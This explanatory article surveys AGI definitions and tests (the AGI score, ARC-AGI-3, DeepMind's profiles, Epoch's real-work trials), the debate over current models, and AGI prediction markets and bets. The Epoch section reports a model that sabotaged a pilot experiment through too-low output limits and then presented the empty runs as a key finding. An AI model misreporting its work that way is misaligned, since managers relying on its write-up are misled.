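"A Definition of AGI" tests a model on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people did well. For example, if people who are good at remembering word lists are also good at remembering stories, both tests probably draw on a shared ability. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a model that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

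| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a probability problem with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | spot repeats in simultaneous streams of images and sounds | 2 | 4 |
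| Long-term memory storage | summarize the ending of a draft shown yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil, without inventing facts in other answers | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
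| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into parts with their own points. For example, GPT-5 lost three points in on-the-spot reasoning, two on finding hidden patterns and one on the sorting task. Both models got four of the six points for retrieving ideas fluently but none of the four for avoiding made-up facts. One sample question on made-up facts is about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

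A person who does well on a few of these tests will probably do well on the others, because the abilities tend to go together in people. An examiner can't make the same inference about a model. GPT-5, for example, has full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories.

Each of the ten abilities contributes at most 10 points, so a model that scores zero on one of them can score at most 90. GPT-5 is 43 points short of 100, and memory storage accounts for 10 of those. A successor that fixed everything else would score 90 but still forget by the next day what a user had taught it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example, describe the problem as a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

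"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that its equal weights are one of several reasonable choices. The weights affect scores below 100 but not the threshold, because a model needs full marks on all ten abilities to reach 100. They matter when people treat the total as the fraction of progress made toward AGI, as they are likely to with a figure like "57 percent".

The method of averaging matters even more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets a model make up for a missing ability with a strong one. It combines a range of averages, some of which penalize low scores much more heavily, and gives GPT-5 about 24 percent. With the same test results, a milder penalty, such as averaging the square roots of the ten scores and squaring the result, gives 49 percent. A geometric mean gives zero, because it multiplies the ten scores together and one of them is zero.

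The AGI score is based on a list of tasks with examples, which people grade by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two graders may arrive at different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers it a strength that the approach uses a theory its proponents can't revise, since psychologists developed it for people long before anyone used it to judge AI. But the paper points out that graders still have to decide how to adapt the human tests, how to weight the abilities and under what conditions to test a model's memory.

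If a model saves notes in a file and reads them the next day, a lenient grader could give it most of the 10 points for memory storage, while a strict one could give it none because the model itself hasn't learned anything. Hendrycks and colleagues lean toward the strict view. They call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a very long input to make up for missing long-term memory, or internet search to make up for unreliable recall.

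This ambiguity affects 2026 models more than it affected GPT-5, because developers now usually run models with tools and saved notes. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 with these to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he did not calculate a score. No AGI score seems to have been published for Astra, Fable or any other 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their original figures in November.

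The lack of an updated score is a serious gap in a test meant to end arguments about how close AGI is. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* named visual processing and continual learning as the largest remaining challenges after GPT-5. An updated score would show how much of each challenge remains.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are much narrower and measure how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC Prize, the organization that runs them, would call a system AGI if it could learn every skill that people can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human can". By this standard, a program that plays decent chess after ten million practice games is less intelligent than a person who plays equally well after fifty.

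A task in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of colored grids. The second grid in each pair is a changed copy of the first, for example with every enclosed area now yellow. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from task to task, so memorizing old solutions helps little.

Grok 4's results on these versions encouraged Musk in 2025, and models have since come close to perfect scores on both. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24 percent of the private puzzles. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* gives that model's scores as 66 percent on the original test and 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The best scores by any model are now 99 percent on the original and 96 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

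ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player must find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public played the games. ARC Prize didn't select them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

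Earlier in 2026, models could hardly play these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference between those two scores comes mostly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The score also depended on how much Astra reasoned. At low effort, it scored only 17.5 percent with the Standard harness.

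ARC Prize reports both results but believes that a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra hasn't done. But the people who played the games kept their memories from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison. Anyone using ARC-AGI-3 to settle a claim about AGI would have to choose the harness before seeing the scores.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. R&D World notes that this covers only the levels Astra completed. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

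Measuring efficiency in dollars gives a different result. Astra's run on the semi-private games at that setting cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,300 human attempts. ARC Prize doesn't specify whether "as efficiently as a human" in its definition of AGI refers to actions, time or money.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games in the test have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world. A near-perfect score would also not be enough under the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which counts the abstract reasoning that ARC-AGI measures as part of on-the-spot reasoning, worth at most 10 of 100 points.

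### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems on a scale instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. The grade depends on how many skilled adults a system outperforms and on how wide a range of tasks. A general system is "Competent" if it matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. The chatbots of the time already counted as "Emerging AGI", the lowest grade, so a claim that a model "is AGI" means little on this scale unless it specifies a level.

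The proposal did not include the tests needed to grade a system. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Shane Legg, described in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* how DeepMind would build them. They thought existing tests, including ARC-AGI and the AGI score, did not cover the full range of human cognition or compare models with people rigorously enough.

DeepMind's list also has ten items, but they include attention, social cognition, and metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer may be wrong. Mathematics is not a separate item. DeepMind also leaves speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but would measure it separately. Removing speed from the AGI score would raise GPT-5 from 57 percent to 60 percent (54 out of 90).

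An examiner would first give the model a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally unpublished ones, and have an independent party check the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to match the population, except that everyone in it should have at least the equivalent of a high school education. Finally, the examiner would calculate the percentage of these people that the model outperforms on each faculty.

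The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score, so a strength in one faculty can't hide a weakness in another. A model below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. A model at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the paper still calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, and it doesn't specify which profile counts as AGI.

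Most people would fail a test that required them to be "above the median on all ten" abilities, though it may sound like a description of an average person. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass. People who are good at one tend to be good at the others, but even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong, only one person in 11 would pass.

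Measurement error makes the requirement even harder to meet. Suppose a model is above the median on all ten faculties, and each test has a 90 percent chance of showing this. If the errors are independent, the model would still fail at least one test about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Burnell and colleagues want each percentile reported with its uncertainty, and anyone using the profile to settle a claim would also need a rule for borderline results.

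They also prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and may not be able to separate them. They acknowledge that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A test of recalling historical events, for example, no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. They require at least that the people in the sample get the same tools.

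The paper's example profiles describe hypothetical systems because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Real work at Epoch AI

All these tests measure abilities that are supposed to matter for work, but Epoch AI tests the work directly. In November 2026, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard for employees on any task.

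GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of the standard for employees on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 did 17 points better. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not reflect this large difference in how well they did the work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center, the best result on any task but still below the standard for employees.

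An earlier round in October covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against a rubric of requirements that they would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65 percent.

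Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65 percent is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those results. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, when Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as a key finding about those models. A well-organized write-up of that experiment can earn plenty of points on a rubric, but a manager who relied on the write-up would be worse off than with no experiment.

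The study is strong evidence against the claim that current models can do "almost any" intellectual task on a computer, which Brockman's standard for AGI requires. It is weaker evidence about AGI in general, because eleven tasks from one research group can't represent accounting, law or teaching. Employees' first drafts also get revised, so some of those drafts might not score 100 percent either.

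Epoch's choice of tasks also keeps the score down. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. This makes sense for a test of what models still can't do, but the average then doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can handle. Adding one task with a score of 100 to eleven that average 65 would raise the average to about 68. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay at 65 percent for years while AI takes over most of the work.

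### What a passing score leaves open

Developers know which tests the public watches and can train for them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions to catch models that have memorized answers, and DeepMind wants to keep its tasks secret, but a developer could still write thousands of similar tasks and train on those. A model trained on 5,000 homemade puzzle games could score well on a test's private games without having seen them, but its score would be poor evidence of how it handles a kind of problem it wasn't trained for.

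Tests that use real work are harder to train for than tests that are easy to run and check, because real work varies more. But only people who know the job can grade the results, which makes grading slow and expensive.

The verdict can also depend on which people a model is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues require mastery of every tested ability for a full AGI score, which they distinguish from merely having a college degree. DeepMind would compare models with adults who have at least finished high school, and Epoch compares them with its own staff. ARC Prize recruited ordinary members of the public, but its baseline for each level leaves out anyone who didn't complete that level. If only the best 40 percent of players finished a hard level, the baseline would be about an 80th-percentile player's performance, assuming the best players also used the fewest actions.

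People also tend to raise the threshold once a model has met it. ARC-AGI is now in its third version, and ARC Prize is already considering what the next one should measure. Designers have good reason to replace a test that turns out to be easier than they thought, though to people who think AGI has arrived, this looks like moving the goalposts. A simple way to tell whether it is moving the goalposts is to check whether the designers stated the test's limits before a model passed. ARC Prize did so for ARC-AGI-3, so it was not moving the goalposts when it declined to call Astra AGI.

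### The dispute over current models

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026, argues that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards", artificial systems are now generally intelligent.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, as reproduced by Briefly, starts with the Turing test. In a test held in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The paper's other evidence includes gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solutions to problems from PhD exams, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

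The argument relies on applying the same standard to machines as to people. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. They see no reason to demand perfection or universal expertise from a machine, since no person can do everything well and general intelligence comes in degrees. They describe revising a theory to rule AI out whenever it succeeds at something new as "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

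Chen and colleagues have a point about scores like GPT-5's. A person with severe amnesia would also score zero for storing new memories, yet we wouldn't say that this person lacks general intelligence, so a zero can't show that a model lacks it either. But the same person couldn't hold most jobs, because they require remembering what happened the day before. Someone who defines AGI by the work it can do therefore has good reason to count the zero against the model.

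*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply, identifies this ambiguity in the comment itself, which moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. General intelligence is a kind of mind that people have to different degrees, and by February 2026 there was a decent case that AI had it too. "Artificial general intelligence" has come to mean a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work, so a model can have general intelligence without being AGI.

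Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject the weaker claim as well. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, argues that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of this. It points out that simple chatbots have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting the gullibility of non-expert judges.

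Some of their evidence is out of date. They played down AI's mathematical proofs as isolated solutions to sometimes obscure problems, found by recombining known techniques, but AI systems have since proved much more famous conjectures. Their estimates that AI had small economic effects were also based on earlier models. Their point about flexibility holds up better, since Epoch found in November that even the newest models did worst on open-ended tasks that called for judgment.

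Critics of these tests also object that the same behavior can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs that include people from those that don't, even when they haven't seen the photographs before, but this doesn't show that they reason about people as we do. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same reliability ratings as human evaluators. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

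A test battery that grades only final answers would have missed the difference found in the news study. The researchers could still see that difference in behavior when they looked at cases with poor evidence, so a better test could include such cases. If two systems behaved the same in every situation anyone could devise, a remaining difference in process would not affect what they could do. Burnell and colleagues take this view and measure only what a system can accomplish. For anyone who defines AGI by the process, none of the tests here could establish whether a model qualifies.

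The argument resumed after Astra's release. When Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but thought that Astra met the firm's own definition of AGI. It also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write the definition behind the AGI score but then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

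In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, excluding physical work and dealing with other people. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition. He thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts, which makes the gaps harder to describe. They are also harder to test for than wrong answers, which an examiner can easily count, because it takes an expert to notice that a competent-looking report has missed the main point.

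## Prediction markets and bets on AGI

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, need written rules for deciding who gets paid, because experts can argue for years about whether a model is AGI. The AGI contracts at Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest such markets, pay if a company announces that it has achieved AGI, so no one has to assess the model itself.

### Reading a price as a probability

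A "Yes" share in Polymarket's contract on OpenAI pays $1 if the company announces AGI by the end of 2026, and nothing otherwise. In May 2026 a share cost 14 cents, which Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* presents as a 14 percent chance. A trader who thought the chance was 30 percent would expect to make 16 cents on each share, and would buy more, pushing the price up. Someone who thought it was 5 percent would buy "No" shares at about 86 cents, pushing the price of "Yes" down. The resulting price is roughly an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money they will risk.

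This only works if enough people trade, and very few traded this contract. On May 18, only $10 had changed hands in the previous 24 hours, and the open offers to buy and sell totaled about $9,100, according to Orrery, a site that analyzes prediction markets. Orrery warned that small orders could move the price. A trader who was sure that 14 percent was far too low might have made a few hundred dollars by correcting it, which is little incentive to spend a week researching OpenAI's plans.

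In June the market explorer Struct listed the contract's 25 latest trades, which covered about six days and totaled less than $300. Two accounts made 14 of them. The price that week may have been a sensible estimate, but only a handful of people set it.

Other subjects attract far more money than AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* mentions a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week, almost nine times what people had traded on OpenAI's announcement by June. The Information reported that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in late 2025.

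Bets on model releases also show the risk of insider trading in contracts that depend on what a company does. In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four of the accounts together made over $13,000. An insider's trades make the price more accurate, but other people have little reason to trade against someone who may already know the outcome. The problem is worse for AGI contracts, because a few executives could decide the outcome themselves with an announcement.

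Distant deadlines also distort prices. In June 2026, a share that would pay $1 if any company announced AGI before 2031 cost 73 cents. A buyer who held it until the end of 2030 and won would earn about 7 percent a year, not much more than some safe investments pay. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money, even a very confident trader may not buy the share, and its price can stay below the probability most people would assign.

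### The rules of three contracts

Kalshi has one contract on when OpenAI will achieve AGI and another on when any company will. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduce the rules. Solflare is a digital wallet through which people can trade the contracts.

| Contract | Who has to speak | What they have to announce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative | that it has created an AGI | official information from OpenAI, and a consensus of credible reporting |
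| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI | that it has attained AGI | OpenAI alone |
| Kalshi, any company | a public company, or a private one with enough press coverage | explicitly, that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI | the company, securities filings or any of 19 news outlets |

Kalshi wrote the any-company rule most carefully. It excludes statements about systems that are "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI". It also bars trading by anyone with material inside information and by employees of the organizations that supply the evidence. The list of those organizations includes "company", so the ban seems to cover the staff of whichever company makes the announcement.

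None of the three contracts defines AGI or requires a test. A private company qualifies for the any-company contract if its existence is verifiable and at least two of the listed outlets have covered its finances or profile. A startup whose fundraising was covered by two of those outlets could trigger a payout by issuing a press release that calls an ordinary chatbot AGI.

### Prices in 2026

| Date | Contract | Price of "Yes" | Trading |
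|---|---|---|---|
| about April 3 | Kalshi, OpenAI before 2027 | 15% | not given |
| about April 3 | Kalshi, OpenAI before 2030 | 44% | not given |
| May 18 | Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | 14% | $68,800 since it opened |
| June 3 | Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | 12% | $78,000 since it opened |
| about June 8 | Kalshi, any company before 2029 | 64% | not given |
| about June 8 | Kalshi, any company before 2030 | 71% | not given |
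| about June 11 | Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | about 12% | $78,000, 504 traders |

In late 2025, The Information reported that the two markets gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI during 2026, and the price had hardly moved by May. If an announcement were equally likely in every month, a 13 percent chance at the start of the year would have shrunk to about 8 percent by mid-May, because less time remained. Traders had therefore apparently come to think that an announcement was more likely per month than before. The removal of AGI from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft in April would be a good reason. With so little trading, though, the difference between 8 and 14 percent could also mean nothing.

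A 14 percent chance of an announcement is compatible with very different beliefs about AGI itself. Suppose one trader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that OpenAI will build AGI in time, a 20 percent chance that it would announce it if it did, and a 5 percent chance that it would announce AGI without having it. That comes to 14 percent (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05). Another trader puts these chances at 5, 90 and 10 percent, which also comes to 14 percent (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). Both would consider the same price fair, even though their estimates of the chance of AGI differ by a factor of twelve.

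The any-company prices suggest that traders expect exaggeration, or at least an easy definition. In June they implied a 73 percent chance that some company would announce AGI before 2031. The Information reported that in late 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. The gap is wide, although the two markets had different traders and the prices were about six months apart.

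Kalshi's prices also imply that, if nobody had announced AGI before 2029, the chance of an announcement that year would be about 19 percent (7 of the remaining 36 points). For 2030 it would be about 7 percent (2 of 29). Perhaps the 2030 figure is so low because few people want to tie up their money until 2031 to correct a price. That seems more likely than traders believing that companies which haven't claimed AGI by then will have stopped using the term.

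### Did Brockman's words count?

Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 were an apt test of the rules. He said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but he did not declare on OpenAI's behalf that Astra was AGI.

Polymarket's rule accepts an announcement by "an official representative of the company". The president of OpenAI, speaking at its own press briefing, is surely one, but the words "for me personally" suggest that he was giving his own opinion rather than speaking for the company.

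The rule also requires the representative to announce something. Brockman was answering a question, and he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. When he was asked about a formal declaration, he avoided answering yes or no. People don't usually make announcements this way, though the rule doesn't require a formal declaration.

The announcement has to be that OpenAI "has created" an AGI. "We're there" comes close to that, because the question was about AGI and Astra is OpenAI's own model. The remark that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to this model is weaker. "Welcome to the AGI era" doesn't identify who created what.

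OpenAI's launch announcement makes large claims for Astra, including a 98 percent score on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, but doesn't declare it to be AGI. *The Work Now Within Reach*, by OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, calls Astra "a major step forward in AI capability", which also falls well short of announcing AGI. Press reports differed in emphasis. Constantin wrote that OpenAI's president "says artificial general intelligence has arrived", while Android Authority wrote that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* described the company as "not quite declaring AGI" but coming as close as possible to doing so.

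Polymarket's rule doesn't say what happens if official information and press reports conflict. In June, three months before this mattered, ClearMarket had graded the contract's wording C for clarity because it names several sources but no tie-break. Orrery had rated the risk of a disputed outcome as low.

Polymarket's rule better supports "No". Brockman had an obvious opportunity to make the announcement for OpenAI but chose to speak for himself, and most reports kept that distinction. Still, a reasonable judge could decide that a president who says "we're there" about his own company's product has announced it.

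Kalshi's contracts are easier to apply. The one on OpenAI doesn't mention representatives and accepts evidence only from OpenAI, so a personal opinion that doesn't also appear in the company's documents shouldn't count. The any-company rule requires an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI, and "we're there" is not explicit. Sam Altman's remark before the launch that inventing new things was "very AGI-like" uses one of the excluded expressions. Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" is explicit about AGI but doesn't state that Nvidia or any other company achieved it.

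On Polymarket, somebody proposes an outcome, and if the published evidence is ambiguous, holders of a digital token called UMA decide. The value of a share after the briefing therefore depended partly on how token holders would interpret three or four sentences. Suppose a trader thought there was a 20 percent chance that token holders would accept Brockman's words, and otherwise a 10 percent chance of a clear announcement by the end of December. The share would have been worth 28 cents to that trader (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), even if the trader's opinion of Astra had not changed.

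No news outlet seems to have reported how either market moved after the briefing, or that a dispute or settlement followed. The snapshots by Orrery, ClearMarket and Struct predate the launch, so they don't show current prices. If Polymarket's contract is still open, it runs until December 31, 2026. Altman's August forecast of an internal system that OpenAI would call AGI has the same deadline, and a public statement that OpenAI has such a system could still make the contract pay.

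Polymarket ran a contract with the same wording for 2025. Nobody at OpenAI came close enough to meeting its terms for the exact wording to matter. Struct shows that about 1,000 people traded $358,000 on the 2025 contract, more than four times the amount traded on the 2026 contract by June, and that "Yes" sold for a tenth of a cent near the end.

### Questions about performance

Metaculus, a forecasting site where people compete for accuracy instead of money, defines AGI by what a system can do. It has two questions of this kind, and forecasters estimate the date on which a system will first meet the criteria. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to:

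- pass a Turing test of the kind that would once have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90 percent on a set of sentences in which the meaning of a pronoun depends on common sense
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

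When Metaculus wrote these criteria, they looked like a fair sample of what computers couldn't do. Models are now good enough at mathematics to reach the required exam score. But a developer that trains on a large part of the internet has almost certainly included more than ten SAT exams, and may be unable to count them. A model that solves research problems could therefore fail the exam criterion because its training data included too many SAT exams.

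The other criteria have their own problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than real people in the March 2025 Turing test, but its conversations lasted only about five minutes, and a longer test might have gone differently. The Atari criterion requires someone to test the same system on the game, and a company that sells coding agents has little commercial reason to do that. A question about performance can stay open because a model lacks an ability or because nobody has tested for it.

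The stricter Metaculus question requires a system to get through two hours of questioning, with images and sound as well as text, by judges trying to identify it as a machine. The system must also do very well on a broad set of exam questions and on interview-style programming problems, and, given suitable robotic hands, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from its printed instructions. The model car is a sensible test of general robotic skill, but it means that a system that could do everything a human with a computer can do, which is Musk's definition of AGI, would not count until robotics had advanced enough for it to build the car.

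### The bets of Gary Marcus

The bet that Gary Marcus offered Musk in 2022, against AGI by 2029, was for $100,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, list five tasks that Marcus compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. AI would have to manage at least three of them:

1. watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
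2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
4. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
5. turn arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other experts brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the website of the Long Now Foundation, which he co-founded. Musk had not replied by June 3, and there is no sign that he ever accepted.

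Anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not should be glad to bet on it at even stakes, so Musk's silence could suggest he was less sure than he sounded. But this is weak evidence, because half a million dollars was "chump change" for Musk, as Wadhwa and Marcus put it, and losing to Marcus in public would have been embarrassing.

The list would also have been generous to Musk, because a system that understood films and novels and could formalize proofs would have won him the bet without cooking or writing ordinary software. Those three tasks looked much further apart in 2022 than they do now. But the words "reliably" and "arbitrary" are open to dispute, since a model that converts 95 proofs out of 100 has still not converted arbitrary ones.

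Marcus found an opponent at the end of 2024 in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their bet runs until the end of 2027 and lists ten tasks, of which AI has to manage at least eight. Four come from the earlier offer, whose kitchen task was dropped. Three others are writing biographies without made-up facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning almost any new video game within hours. The last three are producing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

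AI must complete eight of the ten tasks to win, so the seven more ordinary ones aren't enough. It must also do at least one thing that only a tiny fraction of people ever do. A system that could do all the work of a good accountant, lawyer or programmer as well as they do would lose the bet, though it would be AGI under many definitions. Forrester complained, with some justification, that Marcus turned to this list after Astra's release.

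The stakes are more informative than the tasks. Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it fails. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above about 91 percent (20,000 ÷ 22,000), so he was either extremely confident or willing to lose money on average for the sake of a public bet. Marcus comes out ahead at any lower chance, so his acceptance reveals almost nothing about how likely he thought success was.

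### Easy to settle or worth settling

Rules based on announcements are easy to apply because nobody has to hire examiners or agree on a definition, but they let companies influence the result. If xAI releases Grok 5 in January and officially claims AGI, Kalshi's any-company contract should pay the same week, even if the model can't do a routine task such as preparing a tax return. The contract pays nothing if a more cautious company builds something far better but doesn't call it AGI.

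Performance rules keep a company's publicists from deciding whether it has reached AGI, but somebody has to choose the tasks years in advance, and they become worse tests over time. Metaculus's Atari game and Marcus's kitchen task were reasonable guesses about what would be hard, but a model can now be extremely useful while failing both. A model could also pass a list of such tasks and still be unable to replace an office worker.

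A narrow performance question can be as easy to settle as an announcement. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks by September. The only one of the five that came true was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Google DeepMind's model did with 35 points out of 42. The contest already had set problems, a marking scheme and a cutoff for gold. The site graded Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as a miss, but there was no such contest for it, so the site had to decide for itself what "smarter" meant.

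## How a chance for one model can be calculated

Prediction markets derive probabilities from bets by a known procedure, but developers seldom publish how they calculate theirs. One can estimate the chance that a particular model will be AGI by projecting a trend in test scores, converting a forecast of when AGI will arrive, or asking experts. The examples below use simplified inputs to show how each method works, and their results are not estimates for any real model.

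### A common scale for test scores

A single test is a poor basis for a long trend, because early models all score close to zero on it and later ones all score close to 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking tests through models scored on several of them. It fits a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model one number for general capability.

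The index works much like the scoring of school exams when students have sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability C. Each test has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a steep slope, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 25 percent and one with a capability of 150 should score 72 percent. WeirdML has a shallow slope, so the same two models should score 39 and 59 percent. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together.

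Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

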